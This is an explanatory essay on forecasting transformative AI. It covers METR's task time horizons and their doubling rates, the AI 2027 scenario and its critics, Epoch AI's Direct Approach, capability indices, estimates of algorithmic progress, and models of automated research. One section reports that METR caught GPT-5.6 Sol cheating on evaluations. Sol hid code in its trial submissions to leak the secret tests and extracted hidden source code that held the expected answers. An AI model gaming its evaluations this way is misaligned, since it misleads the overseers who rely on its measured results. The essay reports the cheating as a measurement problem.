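Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. At t = h the chance is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The odds of success equal (h/t)^β. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. On a one-hour task its odds of success are 2 to 1, or 67 percent. On a ten-minute task they are 12 to 1, or 92 percent, and on an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20 percent.

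The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the 12 leading models of that period implies that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and the model may finish much sooner. The curve describes only tasks like those in METR's collection, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in two hours. Much of the improvement came from recovering better from mistakes. Kwa's team read 31 of GPT-4's failed attempts, and in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1, a later model, did this in only two of 32 failures, though it gave up too early in 16 of them.

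METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon length is how much experience a model needs in training to get one useful signal. A model can have a long time horizon even if nearly all its training consisted of predicting the next token, so a forecaster can't put METR's figure into Cotra's formula. But if models trained mainly on short-horizon signals can complete day-long tasks, Cotra's long-horizon anchor becomes less plausible.

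### Seven months, four months or 89 days

METR has published several doubling times, which depend on the period and on the tasks.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (about 7 months) | 3.4 times | 12 leading models from 2019 to early 2025, 170 tasks |
| 131 days (about 4 months) | 7 times | Models since 2023, 228 tasks |
| 89 days (about 3 months) | 17 times | Models since 2024, 228 tasks |

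Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the speed-up as a possible change to a four-month doubling time in 2024. The two faster rates in the table come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January. For this version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

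The new tasks account for part of the faster growth. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the original set and 89 days with the new one. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower early values and higher later ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It retested no models from before 2023, so the long-run rate still depends on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

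METR also found an error in its statistical model (METR's progress report, 2026). Correcting it in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent drop is about a third of a doubling, which moves a forecast date by one to two months.

The seven-month rate covers the longest period, but much of it came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing at length before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The 89-day rate describes the period since then, but it comes from few models and METR published no confidence interval for it.

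METR's newest results point to a doubling time between 89 days and four months for the length of tasks AI can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented these results in November, using a revised suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

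### Dates for a month's work and a year's work

In spring 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The number of doublings from there to a longer horizon H is

n = log₂(H/16)

Kwa and colleagues used a threshold of one working month (167 hours), which is 3.4 doublings away. A working year (2,000 hours) is 7 doublings away. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time until each threshold is reached.

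A forecaster may also want the model to succeed more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, and that both doubled at nearly the same rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at about four hours, as read from METR's chart. The higher requirement therefore adds two doublings. The table counts from the beginning of April 2026.

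| Doubling time | Month's work, 50% success | Year's work, 50% success | Month's work, 80% success | Year's work, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | May 2029 | June 2031 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | January 2028 | March 2029 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 | July 2027 | June 2028 |

In 2025, Kwa's team expected the 50 percent horizon to reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slowest rate in the table now gives a date slightly before that range, because the horizon has grown faster than the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. It rose from about two hours for o3 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in a year, or one doubling every four months.

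The November results are consistent with the middle row. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month's work in April 2027 and a year's work in May 2028. This comparison is approximate because the November tasks differ from the earlier ones.

The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons varies by model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. The first is nearly 11 times the second. GPT-5, released three months earlier, already had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon barely changed.

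Stricter standards add much longer delays. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a β of 1, so its horizon is inversely proportional to the odds of success required. The horizon is about 50 minutes at 95 percent success, or odds of 19 to 1, and about 10 minutes at 99 percent. Reaching 99 percent success at a month's work takes 6.6 more doublings than reaching 50 percent, which puts the date in August 2029 with a four-month doubling time and early 2032 with a seven-month one. These figures extend the fitted curve beyond what METR can measure. Kwa and colleagues thought they had too little data to estimate even a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

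The success rate that matters depends on how much work it takes to find and correct a failure. If a program can check the result in seconds, a company can run a model several times and keep an attempt that works. A 50 percent success rate is much less useful if checking a month's work takes another person a week. Repeated attempts also don't help if the 50 percent is an average over tasks of the same length, half of which the model always solves and half of which it never solves.

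### AI 2027 and shrinking doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made this kind of extrapolation widely known. In it, a leading company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This is an AI system that can do all the coding for AI research faster than the company's best engineers, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The AI 2027 timelines forecast, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when such a system would arrive.

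One of its two methods started from the 80 percent horizon at the time, about 15 minutes, and simulated how long the trend would take to reach a range of horizons that a superhuman coder might need. The other method estimated when models would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for the differences between that benchmark and real work.

The doubling time stayed constant in some simulations, but in many others each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, which makes growth faster than exponential. The forecasters had several reasons to expect this. The trend seemed to have sped up in 2024. They also thought that moving from month-long to two-month projects might require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day projects. Finally, a system that matches people on projects of any length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never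 reaches.

Shrinking doublings have a large effect on distant thresholds. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10T. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table gives the wait starting from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Target | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
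|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month) | 14 months | 12 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 28 months | 21 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 41 months | 26 months |
| Any length at all | Never | 40 months |

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the forecast. One objection was that the faster curve barely responds to how capable models are now. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, at about one minute, steady doubling would reach a year's work 40 months later. With shrinking doubling times, the delay would be only about 12 months and the date at which the horizon becomes infinite wouldn't move at all, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve rather than on the data.

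titotal also argued that the authors' reasons supported some acceleration but not this particular formula, and that other curves fitted METR's data while giving very different dates. The model's allowance for AI speeding up research made the fit worse when titotal ran it backwards, and a graph that the project had shared didn't show the curve in the model.

Lifland agreed with several of these criticisms and revised the model. He still expected growth to become faster than exponential, mainly because of the argument about projects of any length, and he defended giving a best estimate even when the evidence is weak. He argued that people will make plans that assume some date, so an explicit model is better than an unstated guess. titotal thought such a detailed model made a guess look more scientific than it was.

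The argument about unlimited horizons is reasonable for an AI system that matches people at everything, but it gives no date. It provides no reason to choose 10 percent over 5 percent, and using 5 percent would double the time until the horizon becomes infinite. It also assumes that people have no horizon of their own. In Kwa's study, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks that take at least a minute.

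Later measurements don't settle whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon rose from one hour to about 40. Those two points fit a steady doubling every 3.4 months, but they also fit a first doubling of 4.3 months followed by doublings that are each 10 percent shorter than the last. For Claude Opus 4.5, released between them, the steady curve gives 6.1 hours and the accelerating curve 4.8. METR's estimate in January 2026 was 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12.2, which is consistent with both. The accelerating curve reaches a year's work in summer 2027, and the steady curve reaches it in April 2028.

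A reader replying to tdo offered evidence against the original accelerating forecast, observing that the scenario's curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the forecasting model.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR's estimate is most precise for a model that succeeds at some tasks and fails at others of about the same length. The best models now succeed at most of METR's tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or longer, so METR described Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a month of work in September 2027 starting from the lower end of that interval, or in October 2026 starting from the upper end.

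Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had the same problem. Its horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, now at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the number literally. There are fewer very long tasks than short ones, and their lengths are more often guesses. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's David Rein also warned readers to take the noise in the estimate seriously, and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

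An error in the level of the horizon affects the forecast less than an error in its growth rate. A tenfold error in the level moves the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months with a four-month doubling time. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all models' estimated horizons together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope more than any single horizon. But if the longest tasks are unusually easy or hard for their length, recent models' horizons will be wrong by more than older models', and the slope will be wrong too.

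In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects task length as a scale because he thinks the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. In Kwa's study, though, task length accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in success rates averaged over all the models. Length is a useful predictor for tasks of that kind, but this result doesn't show that it predicts success on other kinds of work.

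### Runs in which the model cheats

METR (2026) encountered another problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

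Sol's estimated horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes, and it may be too low because Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving them out avoids bias only if Sol cheated about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, and it had more reason to cheat on the ones it couldn't.

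If the time horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster starting from 11 hours in June 2026 expects it to reach a month's work in October 2027. One starting from 71 hours expects that in November 2026, and one starting from 270 hours concludes that Sol has already passed the threshold. The lowest and highest estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, which is more than the number of doublings between Mythos Preview's horizon and a month's work.

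### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are easier to define than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, none involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Lee adds that workplace goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

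Kwa's team tested part of this objection by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rates improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. This suggests that messiness makes models reach a threshold later without slowing their progress. However, even the messier tasks had to have results that a program could score.

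In a comparison using METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the engineers who maintained the code, because the contractors first had to learn how it worked. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. A 16-hour horizon is therefore about one to three hours of work for someone who already knows the job. A forecaster who wants AI to replace experienced staff for a month at a time should add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months with a four-month doubling time.

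OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on their own work, from which Naam calculates 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. He finds that METR's trend would suggest horizons 33 times longer for the same OpenAI models and 41 times longer for the same Google models.

The contractors' lack of familiarity with the code could explain much of this gap, but a factor of roughly two to eight would remain unexplained. Naam also has to infer the expected horizons from a general index of AI capability, because METR hadn't tested the models on those tasks. Even so, his figures imply a much longer wait. The 80 percent horizon would have to double 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month. That would take until November 2029 at four months per doubling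 and until early 2032 at seven.

Naam thinks even these rates are too fast, because OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. This conflicts with Kwa's finding that messy and clean tasks improve at similar rates. Four months is a short period, and employees may give a better model harder tasks, which would hold down its measured success rate. If the slower growth continues, though, METR's trend will give dates that are increasingly too early for the work that companies want to automate.

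METR has added tasks that depend more on judgement. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, their time horizon on checkable tasks was reaching a working week.

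## Converting one anchor into the other

Cotra's threshold is an amount of compute, and METR's is a task length. Comparing them requires a conversion between compute and performance. Finnveden's curves gave a rough one for the language tests of 2020. Researchers have since derived one from the mathematics of loss, estimated others from the results of released models, and built such conversions into simulations of AI research.

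### How long a model can pass for a person

The mathematical version is Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. In this approach, a judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. K is the average number of tokens the judge needs to become confident. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model with a large enough K is at least as competent as the expert it imitates. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program must play at about grandmaster level, because nearly all games end in fewer moves.

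Bayes' rule connects K to the model's loss. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the probability p that a human would write each token and the probability q that the model would. Each token adds ln(p/q) to the evidence for a human author. On human text, this averages out to the average of −ln q minus the average of −ln p. The average of −ln q is the model's loss, and the average of −ln p is E, the loss of a perfect predictor, so the average evidence per token is the reducible loss. (Evidence builds up at a slightly different rate when the model is the author, but the two rates converge as the model improves.)

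Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge stops at the right answer nine times in ten and at the wrong one once in ten, so the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76. Dividing this by the evidence per token gives K for an ideal judge. A human judge needs s times as much text:

K = 1.76 × s / reducible loss

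Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 with the re-estimated constants, so an ideal judge would identify its text after about 11 tokens. People need more tokens, either because they weigh the evidence too cautiously or because they notice only some of it. For example, someone checking whether a computer made a picture looks for odd details, but an ideal judge could also use tiny differences in individual pixels.

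Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the text to imitate because it expects software that can automate science to be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. To pass for a scientist over that length, a model needs a reducible loss of 1.76/5,600, or 0.00031, if the judge is ideal. If the judge needs 53 times as much text as an ideal one, which is Epoch AI's median guess for human judges, a loss of 0.017 is enough. The loss formula then gives the compute-optimal training run for each target. The last row of the table uses 21,000 tokens, the middle of Epoch AI's range for K.

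| Standard | Reducible loss needed | FLOP, Hoffmann's printed constants | FLOP, Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens, ideal judge | 0.00031 | 4 × 10^42 | 8 × 10^38 |
| 5,600 tokens, judge 53 times slower | 0.017 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 21,000 tokens, judge 53 times slower | 0.0044 | 1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |

The slower judge reduces the compute requirement by a factor of billions. With Besiroglu's constants, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about a third, so doubling K takes about 50 times as much compute and raising it tenfold takes about 400,000 times as much. One figure in the table, 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is close to the 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP of the brain-sized run. The closeness is weak support for either method, because small changes to K or s could make the result match almost any anchor.

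### Guesses that move the date by decades

Estimates of both unknowns came from a poll of Epoch AI staff. The 80 percent range for K was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and estimates of s ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. The interactive model draws values from these ranges, gives less weight to requirements close to the size of existing training runs, and compares the rest with a projected supply of effective compute. The projection starts from a cost of $61 million for the largest training run in 2023. The default settings give a median of 2029 for transformative AI, a 57 percent chance by 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

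Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested a version of the forecasting model with a median of 2033. Raising K tenfold, so that an AI has to pass for a scientist over ten papers instead of one, moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. Changes in the opposite direction had little effect, because the forecasting model already assumes that the largest training runs to date were too small.

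The forecast also depends on the scaling constants. In a related version of the model, replacing Hoffmann's constants with Besiroglu's moved the median forecast from 2054 to 2044 and lowered the median compute requirement from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

An experiment could replace some of the guesses. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give s, and repeating the test with different models would show whether s is constant. They also suggest calculating the compute requirement for noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing it with what programs actually needed to master each game.

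Epoch AI describes its result as a soft upper bound on the compute required, because a model may be able to do a job long before it can pass for the person doing it. Similarly, a program can play excellent Go in a style no human would use. Epoch AI allows for this by moving every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP, counted in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30.

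The bound holds only if imitating the text well enough requires the ability to do the work. This is plausible for programming, where the text is the product of the work. If a model writes long programs that can't be told apart from those of human programmers, even by running them, it must be able to program. But a scientific paper reports work done elsewhere. A model could invent convincing measurements, and a judge who has only the paper might not notice. Automating science also requires choosing experiments, carrying them out and responding to surprises, so passing this test may not be enough.

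Forecasters also have no practical way to check when a model has reached the target loss. The two published estimates of E, the irreducible loss, differ by 0.12, about seven times the reducible loss needed for one paper with a slower judge. Forecasters therefore have to trust a curve fitted to much smaller models, trained on internet text instead of scientific papers.

### One scale for models and tests

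Forecasters can avoid the theory by comparing the compute and performance of existing models, but no single test covers them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the tests through the models that took several of them. They give each model a capability c and each test a difficulty d and slope a, then choose the values that best reproduce the scores:

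score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model scores 50 percent when its capability, c, equals the test's difficulty, d. Only the difference between c and d matters, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho's team sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent. On a harder test with a steeper slope, the two models' scores would be much further apart.

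The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI uses the same method, rescaled for readability, in its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula doesn't include dates or compute, yet the capability of the leading models rises roughly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

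The capability scale also converts into METR's time horizons. Across the models with both measurements, the horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69c − 4.58), where c is capability, and capability explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A rise of 0.55 units per year therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. Extending the line to October 2028 gives a capability of 4.4, which the formula converts to a horizon of about 1,900 hours, or almost a working year.

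This forecast assumes that the index grows at a constant rate, but growth may already have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models. When they tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it gave a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations without any acceleration. An apparent speed-up in the index is therefore a reason to look for other evidence.

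A single number can't capture differences between developers. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on the SWE-bench Verified coding test and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better on GeoBench. A separate analysis of almost the same data found that a second component, "Claudiness" (being strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics), explained much of the remaining variation. Ho's team also acknowledges that its tests favour mathematics and reasoning and don't cover most economically useful work.

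### Estimates of algorithmic progress

With capability on one scale, Ho and colleagues can separate the effects of compute and algorithms:

c = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from additional compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models of different sizes trained in the same way have the same b, so comparing them gives k, which averages 0.168 across the three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Among the leading models, b rises by 0.297 a year. A year of algorithmic progress therefore gives the same gain as using about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

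The result depends heavily on k because k is in the exponent. LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4 per year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Ho's team distrusts the higher estimate but has no strong reason to discard it.

Other researchers have used different measures of performance. An earlier paper by Ho's group, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used loss on text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly later models match an earlier level of capability with less compute. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

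| Estimate | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's group, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16 times (median trend) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

MIRI's figure is high partly because matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its level. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, or on other AI-generated text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they include a saving that the first developer to reach that level couldn't have made.

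Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, if compute requirements kept falling at that rate, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurdities but add assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, so it is biased if the developers with the most compute have better or worse algorithms than their rivals.

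A deeper problem is that an algorithm's benefit can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks used for language before them. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less.

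The switch to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's account for most of the gain. These old discoveries saved more and more compute as developers trained larger models, and earlier researchers may have mistaken the growing savings for a steady supply of new discoveries. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 extends the trend by five orders of magnitude.

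*Nanochat*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a small-scale check by matching GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019. The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of six in this 600-fold cost reduction to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years, or slightly less than a factor of two per year, comes from algorithms, better data and more efficient use of the chips. The post's author, who claims no expertise in training language models, suggests that better data contributed the most, a factor of eight.

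The slow rate for a small model is consistent with the faster rates for large models if efficiency gains grow with scale. Data may explain much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have broadly similar designs, yet a gain of ten times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's survey still gives a best guess of about ten times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, once all stages of training are included.

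### What happens if compute growth slows

Compute growth accounts for a little under half of the calendar trend in Ho's figures. Capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.30 coming from algorithms and data. The other 0.25 is what the equation predicts if compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the trend would slow to 0.30 units a year. METR's time horizon would then double every seven or eight months instead of every four.

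A higher estimate of algorithmic progress makes the forecast date for a brain-sized training run earlier, but it doesn't change a date taken from the calendar trend, because that trend already includes past gains from algorithms. The estimate affects only how much the trend would slow if compute stopped growing. It would slow to 0.26 units a year using the LLaMA 2 estimate, or 0.40 using the LLaMA 3.1 estimate.

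This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, researchers discover algorithms by running experiments, and better algorithms become harder to find. Steady algorithmic progress then requires steady growth in the compute available for experiments. Since the same budget pays for training, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute:

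future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

One part of the model was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon nearly three times longer. Using Hoffmann's formula to correct for models with a suboptimal balance of parameters and data improved the fit. But the evidence comes from only two families, and the gains seemed to diminish at the top of the compute range.

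Whitfill's team then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50 percent horizon reaches a month of work in 2033, four years later than it would if compute kept growing at its old rate. The delay for an 80 percent horizon is seven years, because more of the required growth comes after the slowdown begins.

These dates start from METR's old seven-month doubling time. At the four-month rate, the 50 percent horizon reaches a month of work in 2027, before the projected slowdown, which would significantly delay only longer tasks.

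With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Scale-dependent algorithms are another reason to expect a compute slowdown to slow algorithmic progress too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that much of the apparent past improvement in algorithms would not have happened without larger training runs. But Whitfill's model assumes that AI systems cannot make up for scarce compute by doing much better research.

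### Models in which AI does the research

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model keeps Cotra's brain-based compute requirement and includes partial automation in the forecast. Davidson divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates the gap in effective compute between a system that can do 20 percent of them and one that can do them all. A forecaster can therefore look for partial automation years before the final threshold.

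Suppose AGI requires 10^32 FLOP and the gap is a factor of 10,000, so AI would automate a fifth of research tasks at 10^28 FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, automating the remaining tasks would take just under four more years, or less if the automated research speeds up that growth. Davidson's own settings give an AGI date of 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Epoch AI's similar model, GATE, gives 2034.

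The AI Futures Model anchors its forecast to a benchmark rather than to the brain. It extrapolates METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute and sets the threshold at a horizon where AI could do all of an AI company's coding. It then uses forecasts of compute, human labour and experiments to estimate when effective compute will reach the level needed for that horizon. The model also includes the gains from partly automated research, and each doubling of the horizon can be easier than the last.

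The first milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The next is an AI that matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and learn from experiments. The model then estimates how quickly AI could improve itself to superintelligence, which would be far better than the best people at almost every mental task. None of these milestones requires a transformed economy, so their dates aren't directly comparable with Cotra's.

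With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder. Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to 2085, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. The new model puts automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, mainly because it predicts a smaller speedup from partly automated research.

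Thomas Kwa, of METR's time-horizon study, objected that the model has 33 parameters and that one of them, how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. The share of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-curve:

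f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is the steepness. Human researchers work only on the remaining tasks, so automating a share f lets them complete the full set 1/(1 − f) times as fast. They are twice as fast when 50 percent of tasks are automated and a hundred times as fast when 99 percent are.

Kwa assumed that the automated share, f, was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026. For f to rise from the midpoint, 37.5 percent, to 99 percent, the odds of automation, f/(1 − f), have to increase 165-fold. At the midpoint of his range for 1/v, which runs from 1.5 to 4.2, that increase takes about two million times more effective compute. He assumed that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 each year. At that pace, f reaches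 99 percent after 5.7 years, in late 2031. The ends of his range for 1/v give early 2029 and mid-2034.

Kwa's simulations also include faster research, slower growth in compute and labour after 2029, and ideas that become harder to find, and their median is 2032. The agreement with Lifland is only moderate support for either forecast, because Kwa derived his model from the AI Futures Model and took many parameters from similar work. He spent about 15 hours on the model and described its values as educated guesses. He also doubted that it could be tested on past data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Replacing the time horizon made the forecast less sensitive to one assumption, but the forecast now depends on how much work can be automated at a given level of effective compute, which nobody has measured well.

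Both models also depend on how much algorithms improve with additional research. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, AI researchers could in theory produce ever faster progress without additional compute. Published estimates fall above and below this threshold. Epoch AI's survey notes that a faster past rate of algorithmic progress makes this acceleration look more likely. Scale-dependent algorithms make it look less likely, because researchers would get credit for gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, the survey's author considers the acceleration less likely than before but still possible.

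### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. But Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4.5's at only 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress. Their equation attributes the whole difference to better algorithms and data. Much of it probably came from reinforcement learning and from inference compute, the compute a model uses while reasoning and answering.

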